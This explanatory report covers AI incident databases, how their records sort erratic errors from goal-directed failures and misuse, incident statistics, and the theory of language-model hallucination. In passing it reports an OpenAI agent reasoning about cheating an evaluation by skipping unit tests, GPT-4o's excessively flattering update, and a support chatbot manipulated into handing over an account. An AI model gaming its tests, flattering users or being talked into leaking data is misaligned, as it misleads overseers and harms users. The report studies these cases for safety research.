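# Hallucination and unreliability in deployed AI: what the incident record shows about erratic failure

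## What counts as an AI incident, and the ways AI systems fail

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused or nearly caused harm. Several public databases collect these events, mostly from news reports, and are among the few sources of evidence on how AI fails once people depend on it.

In two of the best-known cases, AI systems with little technology in common failed at ordinary tasks, with results nobody involved wanted. In 2023, lawyers in New York filed a brief in Mata v. Avianca, an injury suit against an airline, that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. In 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an automated test car run by Uber struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road, after its software failed to classify her consistently or predict her path. The invented court decisions are an example of hallucination, the usual word for a false statement that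 a generative model (one that produces text, images or other content) presents as fact.

### Incidents and hazards

Record keepers disagree about whether near misses count as incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, include them, counting any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. A system played a part if the particular harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. It need not be the only or main cause. The guide says "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether it is true.

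They define a near harm as a chain of events that was leading to harm until something outside the system stopped it. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its safeguard worked. They also exclude errors without consequences. A hallucinated citation is an incident if a lawyer files it in a motion, but not if the lawyer deletes it from the draft.

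*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a narrower definition. It limits "incident" to events that cause actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights or of the laws protecting them, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, are hazards. The near miss between the robot and the worker is therefore a hazard under the OECD definition, although the other collection counts it as an incident.

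The wider usage works better for studying error, because a near miss and an injury can have the same cause and differ only in luck. Under that usage, a hazard is a harm that could happen but has not yet happened or nearly happened. The OECD's monitor of AI news gave that label to an article forecasting that advanced AI could do serious economic damage. The AI Incident Database has a similar category, the "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that after two years of public operation, the database's editors had a backlog of such material, none of which met their test for an incident.

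### Who keeps the records

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began as a spreadsheet in 2018. Partnership on AI introduced it to the public in 2020 in *When AI Systems Fail*, arguing that people can avoid repeating failures only if they know about them. A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) recalls that the database's makers rejected "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" because they left out intended harm, and "hazard" and "vulnerability" because they did not describe events. They chose "incident" because it covered everything, so the database includes both deepfake fraud and honest error.

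Anyone may submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors review each submission. No law requires anyone to report to AIID, whereas US law requires airlines to report accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration. AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore describes the contents as "public incidents", meaning those noticed enough to reach the popular or research press. The contents also depend heavily on who looks for incidents. The contributor list on AIID's *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with more than five times as many new incidents as the next entry, which combines anonymous submitters. In 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, described the whole field as dependent on citizen reports, volunteers and irregular donations.

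The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and classify incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. The OECD does not verify the underlying stories. The monitor adds follow-up articles to an event for four days. Later coverage is likely to enter as a separate event, so a case can appear more than once if a trial or an investigation brings it back into the news.

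AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a broader scope, covering controversies as well as harms, and ordinary algorithms as well as AI. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it started in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and has since become an open repository independent of government and industry. Like AIID, it reviews submissions from the public. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology builds its AI Incident Tracker by running a language model over AIID's reports, so agreement between the tracker and AIID does not independently confirm that an event took place.

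AIID assigns each event one number and files every article, court filing or regulator's notice about it under that number as a "report". For example, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors. Under the editors' rules, a later apology or sanction would add a report to that incident rather than create a new one. A distinct event normally gets its own number, but editors may file it as a "variant" of a known incident if the same system failed for similar reasons and did similar harm.

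What counts as one incident still varies, from a coordinated deepfake campaign to a single bad court motion. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure, or one that spreads across many deployments of the same model, should count once or many times. The same error reaching thousands of users may leave no more trace in the record than a mistake that happened once.

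### Mistakes, wrong goals and misuse

An erratic failure is a harmful error that serves none of the system's goals and that users could not easily foresee. The invented court decisions are a clear example. A goal-directed failure is harm from a system that steadily pursues an aim its makers or users did not want. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. The OECD's monitor recorded one example in which people cheated on exams with smart glasses connected to two AI models, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

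The clearest examples of AI systems pursuing an unwanted aim come from testing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an evaluation of one of OpenAI's agents, an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on its own, for instance by running code. The agent's written reasoning contained a strategy for cheating the evaluation by skipping unit tests, which are small checks of whether a piece of code works. Its behavior was directed at getting a passing result rather than producing the working software its makers wanted. This was a hazard because nobody was harmed.

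Legal definitions differ on whether an incident requires actual harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, even if no one is injured. The deception must materially raise the risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

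Other schemes divide failures in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates malicious use from malfunctions, and splits malfunctions into reliability problems and loss of control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and "structural risks", for which no single person or system is at fault. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes by whether the system knew that it was causing harm its developer did not intend. An agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line, unaware that the line needed maintenance, has made a mistake. They caution that the areas overlap.

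AIID's editors use the headings misuse, failure and security, with no separate heading for systems that pursue a wrong goal. Such cases would most naturally go under failure, along with invented citations. The security heading covers attacks on AI systems, such as manipulating a support chatbot into handing over a customer's account. This is misuse as defined above, because a person intended the harm, even though the chatbot also failed.

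Some incidents are hard to classify as misuse, misalignment or mistake. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Nobody had set out to do harm with it, which rules out misuse. Training that rewards approval might be expected to produce flattery, because users may give good ratings to answers that are agreeable and wrong, as Ezell and colleagues note. The flattery could reflect an unwanted aim or a badly tuned habit with no aim behind it, and the two would look much the same from outside. OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined badly. Shah and colleagues define "knowing" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias learned in training, so they could well call this misalignment, while someone who wants to see evidence of planning would call it a mistake.

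Determining whether a failure was an error or the result of a system pursuing a goal would require details of its training and logs of its reasoning. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases usually lack this information because reporting is voluntary and the information is sensitive. This biases the record toward errors, because if nobody can see that a system was pursuing a goal, its failure will probably be recorded as an error.

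### Two meanings of "erratic"

"Erratic" can mean that a failure surprises the people who rely on the system, or that the system behaves differently from one run to the next. A support chatbot that quotes the same withdrawn refund policy to every customer is erratic only in the first sense, though writers often don't distinguish the two.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency and predictability separately. For consistency, they run an agent several times on each task, compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of runs that succeed, and average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. For predictability, they compare the agent's stated confidence with its results. The agent should succeed on about 80 percent of the tasks for which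 it reports 80 percent confidence.

Two agents can have the same average accuracy, the figure most benchmarks publish, but differ in how consistent they are and how well their confidence matches their success rate. For example, two hypothetical agents might each succeed half the time. Agent A always succeeds at five tasks out of ten and always fails at the other five, but reports 90 percent confidence on all of them. Its consistency is 1, the maximum, but its confidence is 40 points above its success rate and doesn't show users which tasks will fail. Agent B has an even chance of succeeding at every task and reports 50 percent confidence. Its consistency is 0, but its confidence exactly matches its success rate.

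Anyone who tries Agent A on all ten tasks will find its five faults, which will still be there the next day for an engineer to fix. Agent B is harder to test because it can pass a task in the morning and fail the same task in the afternoon. The earlier definition of erratic failure requires surprise and the absence of a goal, but does not specify whether the error would recur. Surprise is common even among developers, who often cannot anticipate the specific ways their models will fail, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

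Variation between runs can also help show whether a system has a wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes between runs on the same task. They link bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and variance to being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal. A system with a wrong goal should produce the same kind of bad outcome repeatedly, but a bad outcome can also repeat without a goal, as the chatbot with the withdrawn policy shows. Varied behavior doesn't rule out a goal either, since an agent can reach the same end by different steps. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's steps separately from its outcome.

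Researchers disagree about where the danger lies. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their safety plan because they judge them much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. In their view, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, already works well when there is no adversary. Hägele and colleagues expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

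Many arguments about AI risk involve a system that competently pursues the wrong goal, but most of the unintended failures on record look like mistakes. This pattern may be evidence against those arguments, or it may only reflect what AI systems have been able to do so far and what outsiders have been able to see.

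## How much of the incident record these failures make up

Mistakes are probably the largest class of unintended harm in the AI Incident Database, but not the largest class of harm overall. In about half of the incidents, someone intended the outcome, often a fraudster using a deepfake (a synthetic video, image or voice recording that imitates a real person). The exact share due to mistakes depends on which incidents are included and which labels count as mistakes.

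### A breakdown of 988 incidents

The most detailed counts use a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which keeps the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. The scheme has seven domains, split into 23 subdomains, and further labels for whether the outcome was intentional and whether a human or an AI system was the main cause. A language model assigns the labels. One version of the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covers 988 incidents.

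The largest domain is malicious actors, with 283 incidents, or 29 percent of the total. AI system safety, failures and limitations come next with 261 (26 percent), then discrimination and toxicity with 219 (22 percent), misinformation with 109 (11 percent), and privacy and security with 76 (8 percent). The last two, human-computer interaction and socioeconomic or environmental harm, together account for the remaining 40.

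The order changes among the subdomains, where "Lack of capability or robustness" is the largest with 253 incidents, 26 percent of the total. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 193 (20 percent), unfair discrimination and misrepresentation for 115 (12 percent), and false or misleading information for 105 (11 percent). Lack of capability means a failure to perform "reliably or effectively under varying conditions". This is the closest label to erratic failure, though it also includes errors that users could have foreseen.

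This label also accounts for nearly all of its domain. If the domain and subdomain labels agree, all 253 incidents are among the 261 system failures and make up 97 percent of them. That leaves eight incidents for the domain's other four subdomains: AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, AI with dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, and AI welfare. In that case, at most eight of the 988 incidents, under 1 percent, could carry the first of these labels, which is the closest to goal-directed failure. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which produces the labels, also puts the "overwhelming majority" of system failures under lack of capability.

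The remainder of eight has changed between versions, however. An earlier version of the same AI Incident Database page had 270 system failures and 252 cases of lack of capability, a difference of 18. The number of system failures later fell by nine while the database grew, presumably because some incidents were relabelled. The remainder is small in both versions, but relabelling about nine incidents can halve it.

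On the page with 988 incidents, 560 are classed as unintentional (57 percent), 416 as intentional (42 percent) and 12 as unclear. "Intentional" is broader than misuse because it covers any outcome that someone pursuing a goal would have expected. A company's secret scoring of job applicants, for example, could count as intentional without the company being a malicious actor. The malicious-actors domain holds only 283 incidents, so at least 133 of the 416 intentional incidents fall outside it.

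The scheme also lists AI as the main cause of 699 incidents and humans as the main cause of 281. Even if all the human-caused incidents and the eight with some other cause were intentional, at least 127 incidents would be labelled both "AI" and "intentional". Having both labels isn't evidence that an AI had aims of its own, because the scheme's example of an intentional risk is an AI that somebody has programmed to deceive.

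### How the definition changes the share

Excluding the 283 malicious-actor incidents leaves 705, of which lack of capability makes up 36 percent. Anyone asking how often AI systems fail by accident would use this smaller total, but a bank deciding what to guard against would probably include misuse.

Whether to count misinformation matters about as much. MIT's scheme describes false or misleading information as something AI systems "inadvertently generate or spread", and puts deliberate disinformation under malicious actors. A chatbot's invented refund policy is both a false statement and a failure to perform reliably, but the classifier must choose one subdomain. Leaving out the 105 false-information incidents would therefore exclude some of the clearest hallucinations. Including them brings the count to 358.

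| Incidents in the total | Lack of capability only (253) | With false information (358) |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents (988) | 26% | 36% |
| All except malicious actors (705) | 36% | 51% |
| Unintentional only (560) | at most 45% | at most 64% |

The last row gives upper limits because AIID's page doesn't break intent down by subdomain. The 64 percent figure is correct only if all 358 incidents were unintentional. The share would be lowest if every malicious-actor incident was intentional and the 133 other intentional incidents and the 12 unclear ones all came from these two subdomains. That would leave 213 unintentional errors, or 38 percent of the 560. The true figure is probably much closer to 64 percent, since few people deliberately deploy a system that doesn't work.

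Even 358 may be too low, because some errors go under other headings. When police arrest the wrong person after a false facial recognition match, the system has made a mistake, but the classifier could reasonably file the case under discrimination, which has a subdomain for systems that work less well for some groups than for others.

It is therefore fair to call these failures "dominant" among unintended failures, if the word means the largest class and false information counts as unreliability. They are not dominant in the database as a whole under any definition in the table.

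### The growth of misuse

Misuse was rare in the early record. Under an older classification scheme, pairs of annotators from Georgetown's CSET independently classified 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 72 as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. Even with every incident included, a count made then would have supported the claim that accidents dominate.

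Incidents involving malicious actors rose from 157 in the earlier version of AIID's page to 283 in the version covering 988 incidents, moving that category from third place to first. Fraud rose from 105 to 193, while lack of capability went from 252 to 253. A later count by MIT put malicious actors at 426 incidents, or 35 percent of the total, including 329 cases of fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. System failures made up 22 percent. These figures imply a total of about 1,200 incidents, of which about 270 were system failures.

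The number of recorded system failures therefore barely changed while the database added more than 200 incidents. Relabelling may account for part of this, but most of the growth was in misuse. According to MIT, the share of incidents due to lack of capability fell between 2021 and 2025, while the shares due to fraud and intentional harm rose each year. The share due to errors can fall even if systems become no more reliable, because it shrinks when the number of errors holds steady and scams multiply.

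MIT attributed 57 percent of incidents in 2025 to malicious actors. That leaves at most 43 percent for all other domains, so erratic failures cannot have been the majority that year unless the labels are badly wrong. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents. Malicious actors are still the largest domain and system failures the second largest, and MIT still puts the intentional share at about half.

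The news site Cybernews got a similar result when it sorted AIID's 346 entries for 2025 by type. It found that 179 of them, or 52 percent, involved synthetic voice, video or image impersonation, Voice&Data reported. According to TechRound, Cybernews found deceptive misuse more often than technical faults or accidental errors. Its count is a useful check on MIT's labels, though both classifications use AIID's entries.

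Deepfakes became more common as the tools improved. Booth (2026), in TIME's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in incidents before 2023. Since then, deepfake video has appeared in more incidents than all three combined. Reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. Better technology tends to reduce how often cars fail to detect cyclists, but it also makes fake videos more convincing, so it can lower the number of one kind of incident while raising the number of the other.

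*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), an analysis of 499 publicly reported incidents, found that most arose from the way people used the systems, and that the people harmed were often not the users. The first finding covers careless use as well as deliberate misuse. A lawyer who files AI-invented citations without checking them, for example, hurts a client without meaning to.

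AIID's own summaries give a more recent picture. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026 into ten themes. Four of them consist mainly of deliberate deception or abuse:

- scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents
- political influence operations, with 25
- synthetic sexual imagery, with 12
- other misuse of people's identity, privacy or likeness, with 12

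Together they account for 76 incidents, or 51 percent. The two themes closest to unreliability are failures in legal and other formal records, with 19 incidents, and physical systems such as robotaxis and delivery robots, with 18. These two themes total 37 incidents, or 25 percent.

The remaining 35 incidents cover chatbots and personal safety (11), AI agents and cybersecurity (11), public-sector decisions (8), and economic harms (5). Some of these are errors too. The public-sector theme includes two arrests after allegedly false facial recognition matches, and an automated moderation system that wrongly banned more than 8,000 Discord users. The AI agents theme includes an assistant inside Meta that gave advice that allegedly exposed sensitive data. The political theme also includes two mistakes. The chatbots Gemini and Grok misidentified an authentic photograph of a graveyard, and Grok labelled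 a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake. Counting these six incidents as unreliability would raise its total to 43, or 29 percent.

### Counting incidents and weighing them

All these figures give each incident the same weight, regardless of how much harm it caused. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database recorded a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least US$28 million. Its next entry was an autonomous bus that hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, injuring nobody.

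However, weighting incidents by harm would not necessarily make misuse count for more. The roundup for May to July includes a report that Google's earthquake alert system underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. That single error could outweigh hundreds of scams in the number of people affected. A comparison by deaths would depend on how many people a warning would have saved, which is very hard to establish.

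MIT tries to solve this by rating severity. It scores ten types of harm separately, including physical injury, financial loss and property damage, on a scale adapted from CSET's that runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Visitors to the tracker can filter its charts by severity and cause, but MIT's written findings include no figures comparing the severity of errors with that of misuse. The closest MIT comes is reporting that incidents causing moderate or severe harm of several types at once almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, and that malicious actors have accounted for a significantly larger share of them over the past five years.

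Misuse has therefore grown as a share of serious incidents as well as of all incidents. But the finding excludes events that caused severe harm of only one kind, which could easily include fatal road accidents. It also measures only the change in share, so it doesn't show which cause is more common.

Most incidents in CSET's early set did little harm. The annotators rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, with 16 unclear. Eight incidents involved a death, but at most seven can have been rated severe or higher. CSET defines "severe" to include incidents in which a small number of people died, so the annotators seem to have departed from the scale at least once.

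### How far to trust the labels

The MIT labels come from software made by the company Arcola AI. According to the AI Incident Database, an earlier version made two requests per incident to Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The model summarized the reports and chose a domain, a subdomain and the causal labels in response to the first request, and rated the severity of each harm in response to the second.

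Changes to this software can change the statistics without any new events. According to *Incident Tracker* (2025), an update note on the project, a June 2025 revision reclassified the full dataset and replaced a 0-to-10 severity scale with the present one. The share of incidents that would count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act was 35 percent when the tracker held about 1,200 incidents, and is 26 percent now that it holds 1,600. Both shares come to roughly 420 incidents, so either almost none of the 400 or so added since were high-risk, or the classifier now labels some of the older ones differently.

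MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial to test whether the labels can be trusted. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, using only the reports in AIID and the same instructions as the software. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating. MIT compared the labels from eight language models with this consensus, and the standard to beat was the reviewers' agreement with each other before the discussion.

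For severity, they measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa. It penalizes each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so rating an incident 1 when the other reviewer chose 4 costs nine times as much as being one step apart. The statistic then compares the total with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

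A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two reviewers scored 0.31 on severity, so their weighted disagreement was 69 percent of what chance would have produced. They agreed more on the AI Act's risk levels, scoring 0.56.

Several models matched or beat the human standard on severity, domain and cause without any change to their instructions, but the standard for severity was low. If two informed people reading the same news reports cannot agree on how bad an event was, a ranking of errors and misuse by severity will depend heavily on who rates them. MIT suggests that incomplete reports, differences in the reviewers' experience and the judgment that the categories require all contributed to the disagreement.

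The shares above depend more on the domain and subdomain labels, and the trial was too small to settle much about those. With ten incidents, a single changed label moves the score by ten percentage points. A model that matched the consensus on eight of ten could have a true success rate from about 45 to 97 percent. The researchers treat differences of one or two incidents as noise. They also used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and to report the improved results, and they plan to hold back a fresh set for later checks.

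Some models also gave different answers when the researchers ran them three times on the same incident. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its classification 94 percent of the time on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69 percent of the time.

Many incidents fit more than one label, which would be a problem even for a more accurate classifier. CSET's annotators could give an incident several causes. They chose "specification" (the system's behavior did not match what its designer or operator really wanted) for 45 of their 100 incidents and "robustness" (the system became unsafe because of its surroundings or its inputs) for 35. Under MIT's scheme, lack of capability or robustness accounts for almost the whole system-failure domain. This difference may come more from the labels available in each scheme than from the failures themselves.

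A third scheme classifies incidents by technical cause. Its annotators record known causes separately from suspected ones, because news stories rarely explain how a system worked. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known cause is generalization failure, with 68 incidents. This means that a model failed to cope with cases that differ from those it learned from. Autonomous driving and facial recognition are the most common uses in this set, so it reflects older systems more than chatbots.

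### Missing reports and missing exposure

AIID depends on news coverage, so its counts follow press attention. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI, and that global reporting captures only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note the criticism that relying on news coverage limits what can be learned from AIID about failures of implementation.

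Gaps in reporting probably affect errors and misuse differently. A deepfake of a president is public from the start, and fact-checkers look for such videos. A chatbot's wrong answer to one person may go unnoticed even by that person, which would make errors look rarer than they are. Fraud may also go unreported because victims are too embarrassed to come forward. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, according to Booth, partly because reports of a scam name the platform that carried it and not the tool that made it. Nobody has measured whether errors or misuse have the larger gap in reporting.

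Mandatory reporting will close only part of this gap. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents to the authorities, so ordinary mistakes can go unreported. Serious incidents can also come to light late. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical.

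The editors' interests also shape the record. While following reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through the local press for earlier cases that foreign outlets had missed. As a result, at least 14 of the 25 incidents in the roundup's political theme come from Kosovo, as does one of the scams. Without those 15, the four misuse themes would make up 46 percent of the batch instead of 51 percent, and the two unreliability themes 28 percent instead of 25. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

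The date an incident enters the database can also be misleading, because some incidents are added long after they happened. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and the earthquake alerts from February 2023. Additions rose from 108 in the three months to January 2026, by Atherton's count, to 148 in the three months to July. The increase comes partly from new events and partly from editors catching up with old ones.

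Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate without a measure of exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. Of the 18 incidents involving physical systems in the May to July roundup, six involve Waymo's robotaxis and two involve Zoox's. Waymo would have the worse record if the two fleets had driven the same distance, but the better one if its cars had driven ten times as far as Zoox's. Similarly, a doubling of reported chatbot errors could mean that the models got worse, that twice as many people used them, or that more reporters were watching.

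Exposure is even harder to define for misuse. The natural denominator for a robotaxi is miles driven, but for deepfake fraud it might be the number of fake videos made, people who saw them, or attempted scams. The database holds more reports of fraud than of system failure, but without a common unit, we can't conclude that an AI system is more likely to be misused than to be wrong.

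## How a language model comes to state a falsehood with confidence

A language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one because it learns to produce text that resembles other text, and false statements can closely resemble true ones. For example, if a lawyer asks a chatbot for a court decision about an airline passenger scalded by coffee, it might cite *Halloran v. Trans-Baltic Airways*, with a volume number, a page and a year, even though no such case exists.

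### Predicting the next word

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

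This procedure never checks whether a case exists. After "Halloran v.", an airline's name is likely because the question concerned an airline. A volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports and a page number are likely to come next because real citations follow that order. The training text contains thousands of examples of the order, but it may include only once, or never, which volume holds a particular decision, and no rule would let the model infer it.

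In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) base their theory on the difference between patterns and arbitrary facts. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn from examples, but a birthday is an "arbitrary fact" that nothing else in the text implies. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three dates were in the right format but wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

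### A lower bound on errors

Their central argument is that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Take a pile of plausible statements. Half are true, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns from, and half are false, drawn at random. Any language model can sort this pile, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

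error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The error rate on the left is the probability that the model generates a false statement. |*V*| is the number of valid statements, so the second term is tiny when false statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often they occur in real text. An agent whose stated confidence matches its success rate is calibrated in a similar sense.

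Sorting can fail in two ways, and each produces the factor of two. First, a false statement may score above the threshold. It makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the pile, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. Second, true statements may score below the threshold. If these account for 20 percent of real text, they make up 10 percent of the pile, and about 20 percent of a calibrated model's output must also fall below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be false, because there are few true statements below the threshold and the model generates each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|.

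To apply this to court cases, we need to know how often real legal text mentions cases missing from the training sample. Alan Turing found a simple estimate, the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of the mentions in a large sample name a case that appears nowhere else in it, the next mention has about a 20 percent chance of naming a case the sample doesn't contain. A calibrated model leaves about that much probability for unseen cases. It can't distinguish the real ones from the far more numerous names that only sound real, so most of that probability goes to inventions such as *Halloran*.

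For arbitrary facts the full bound, which holds with at least 99 percent probability, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, *N* is the number of examples and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. Kalai and colleagues summarize it by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. That is right for very large samples. With 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 18 percent for 100 million examples and 8 percent for one million, and for 10,000 the formula guarantees nothing. They also prove that a calibrated algorithm can get its error rate down to about *s*, so the bound is close to the best possible.

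Controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) support the relationship. Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once.

### What the theorem assumes

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one correct answer chosen at random, and that users' questions resemble those in training. They admit that the last assumption is unrealistic. Relaxing it, or letting errors into the training text, should usually make the model err more often, so these two assumptions don't weaken the conclusion much.

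Calibration matters more, because a poorly calibrated model can escape the bound. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise declines. Their output looks nothing like the training text, which makes δ large. The theorem therefore applies to base models, which have only been pretrained, and doesn't prove that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. Miao and Kearns made a model less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6 percent of its training examples, and in some cases this halved its hallucinations.

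Some facts are neither arbitrary nor fully predictable. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that an earlier version of the bound, by Kalai and Vempala, treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a model could almost never discover anything. Yet the models they trained proposed chemical formulas and DNA changes that matched results from after the models' knowledge cutoff. They suggest that there is a "frontier" of statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. If each of these statements has an even chance of being true, a model that produces them will state, on average, one falsehood for every discovery.

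This objection is right about science, and it also applies to the 2025 theorem, where the correct answers are also picked at random. It makes little difference to *Halloran*, because general knowledge of aviation law may suggest that some court has ruled on hot coffee, but not the case's name or where to find it.

*Innovation* (2026) identifies another limit of the Kalai–Vempala version, which defines a fact as anything that can occur in the source of the training text. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem because it starts by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, and assumes only that the training text contains no errors.

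Citations are a harder case for the theory. Publications tend to appear in many places, such as reference lists and authors' web pages, so few of them should occur only once in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues concede this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, and suggest that a neural network may simply be worse than a database at storing titles.

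Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found evidence for something close to that. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent of them without extra reasoning. Popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 in recall.

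Models are therefore still more likely to get rare facts wrong, though often because they fail to recall them rather than because they never learned them. Wikipedia is probably a favorable test, since developers are likely to prioritize it in training. A model may never have learned about an obscure trial-court ruling.

### Training that rewards an answer

After pretraining, developers adjust the model with human ratings and other rewards so that it answers questions helpfully. This stage, called post-training, could teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining.

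Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of naming the right case. On a test that counts correct answers, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better. Now suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence below which the examiner would prefer no answer. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and the same guess earns

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

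Abstention still earns 0 and is now the better choice. A model with an 80 percent chance of being right would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. The break-even point is exactly *t*. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.)

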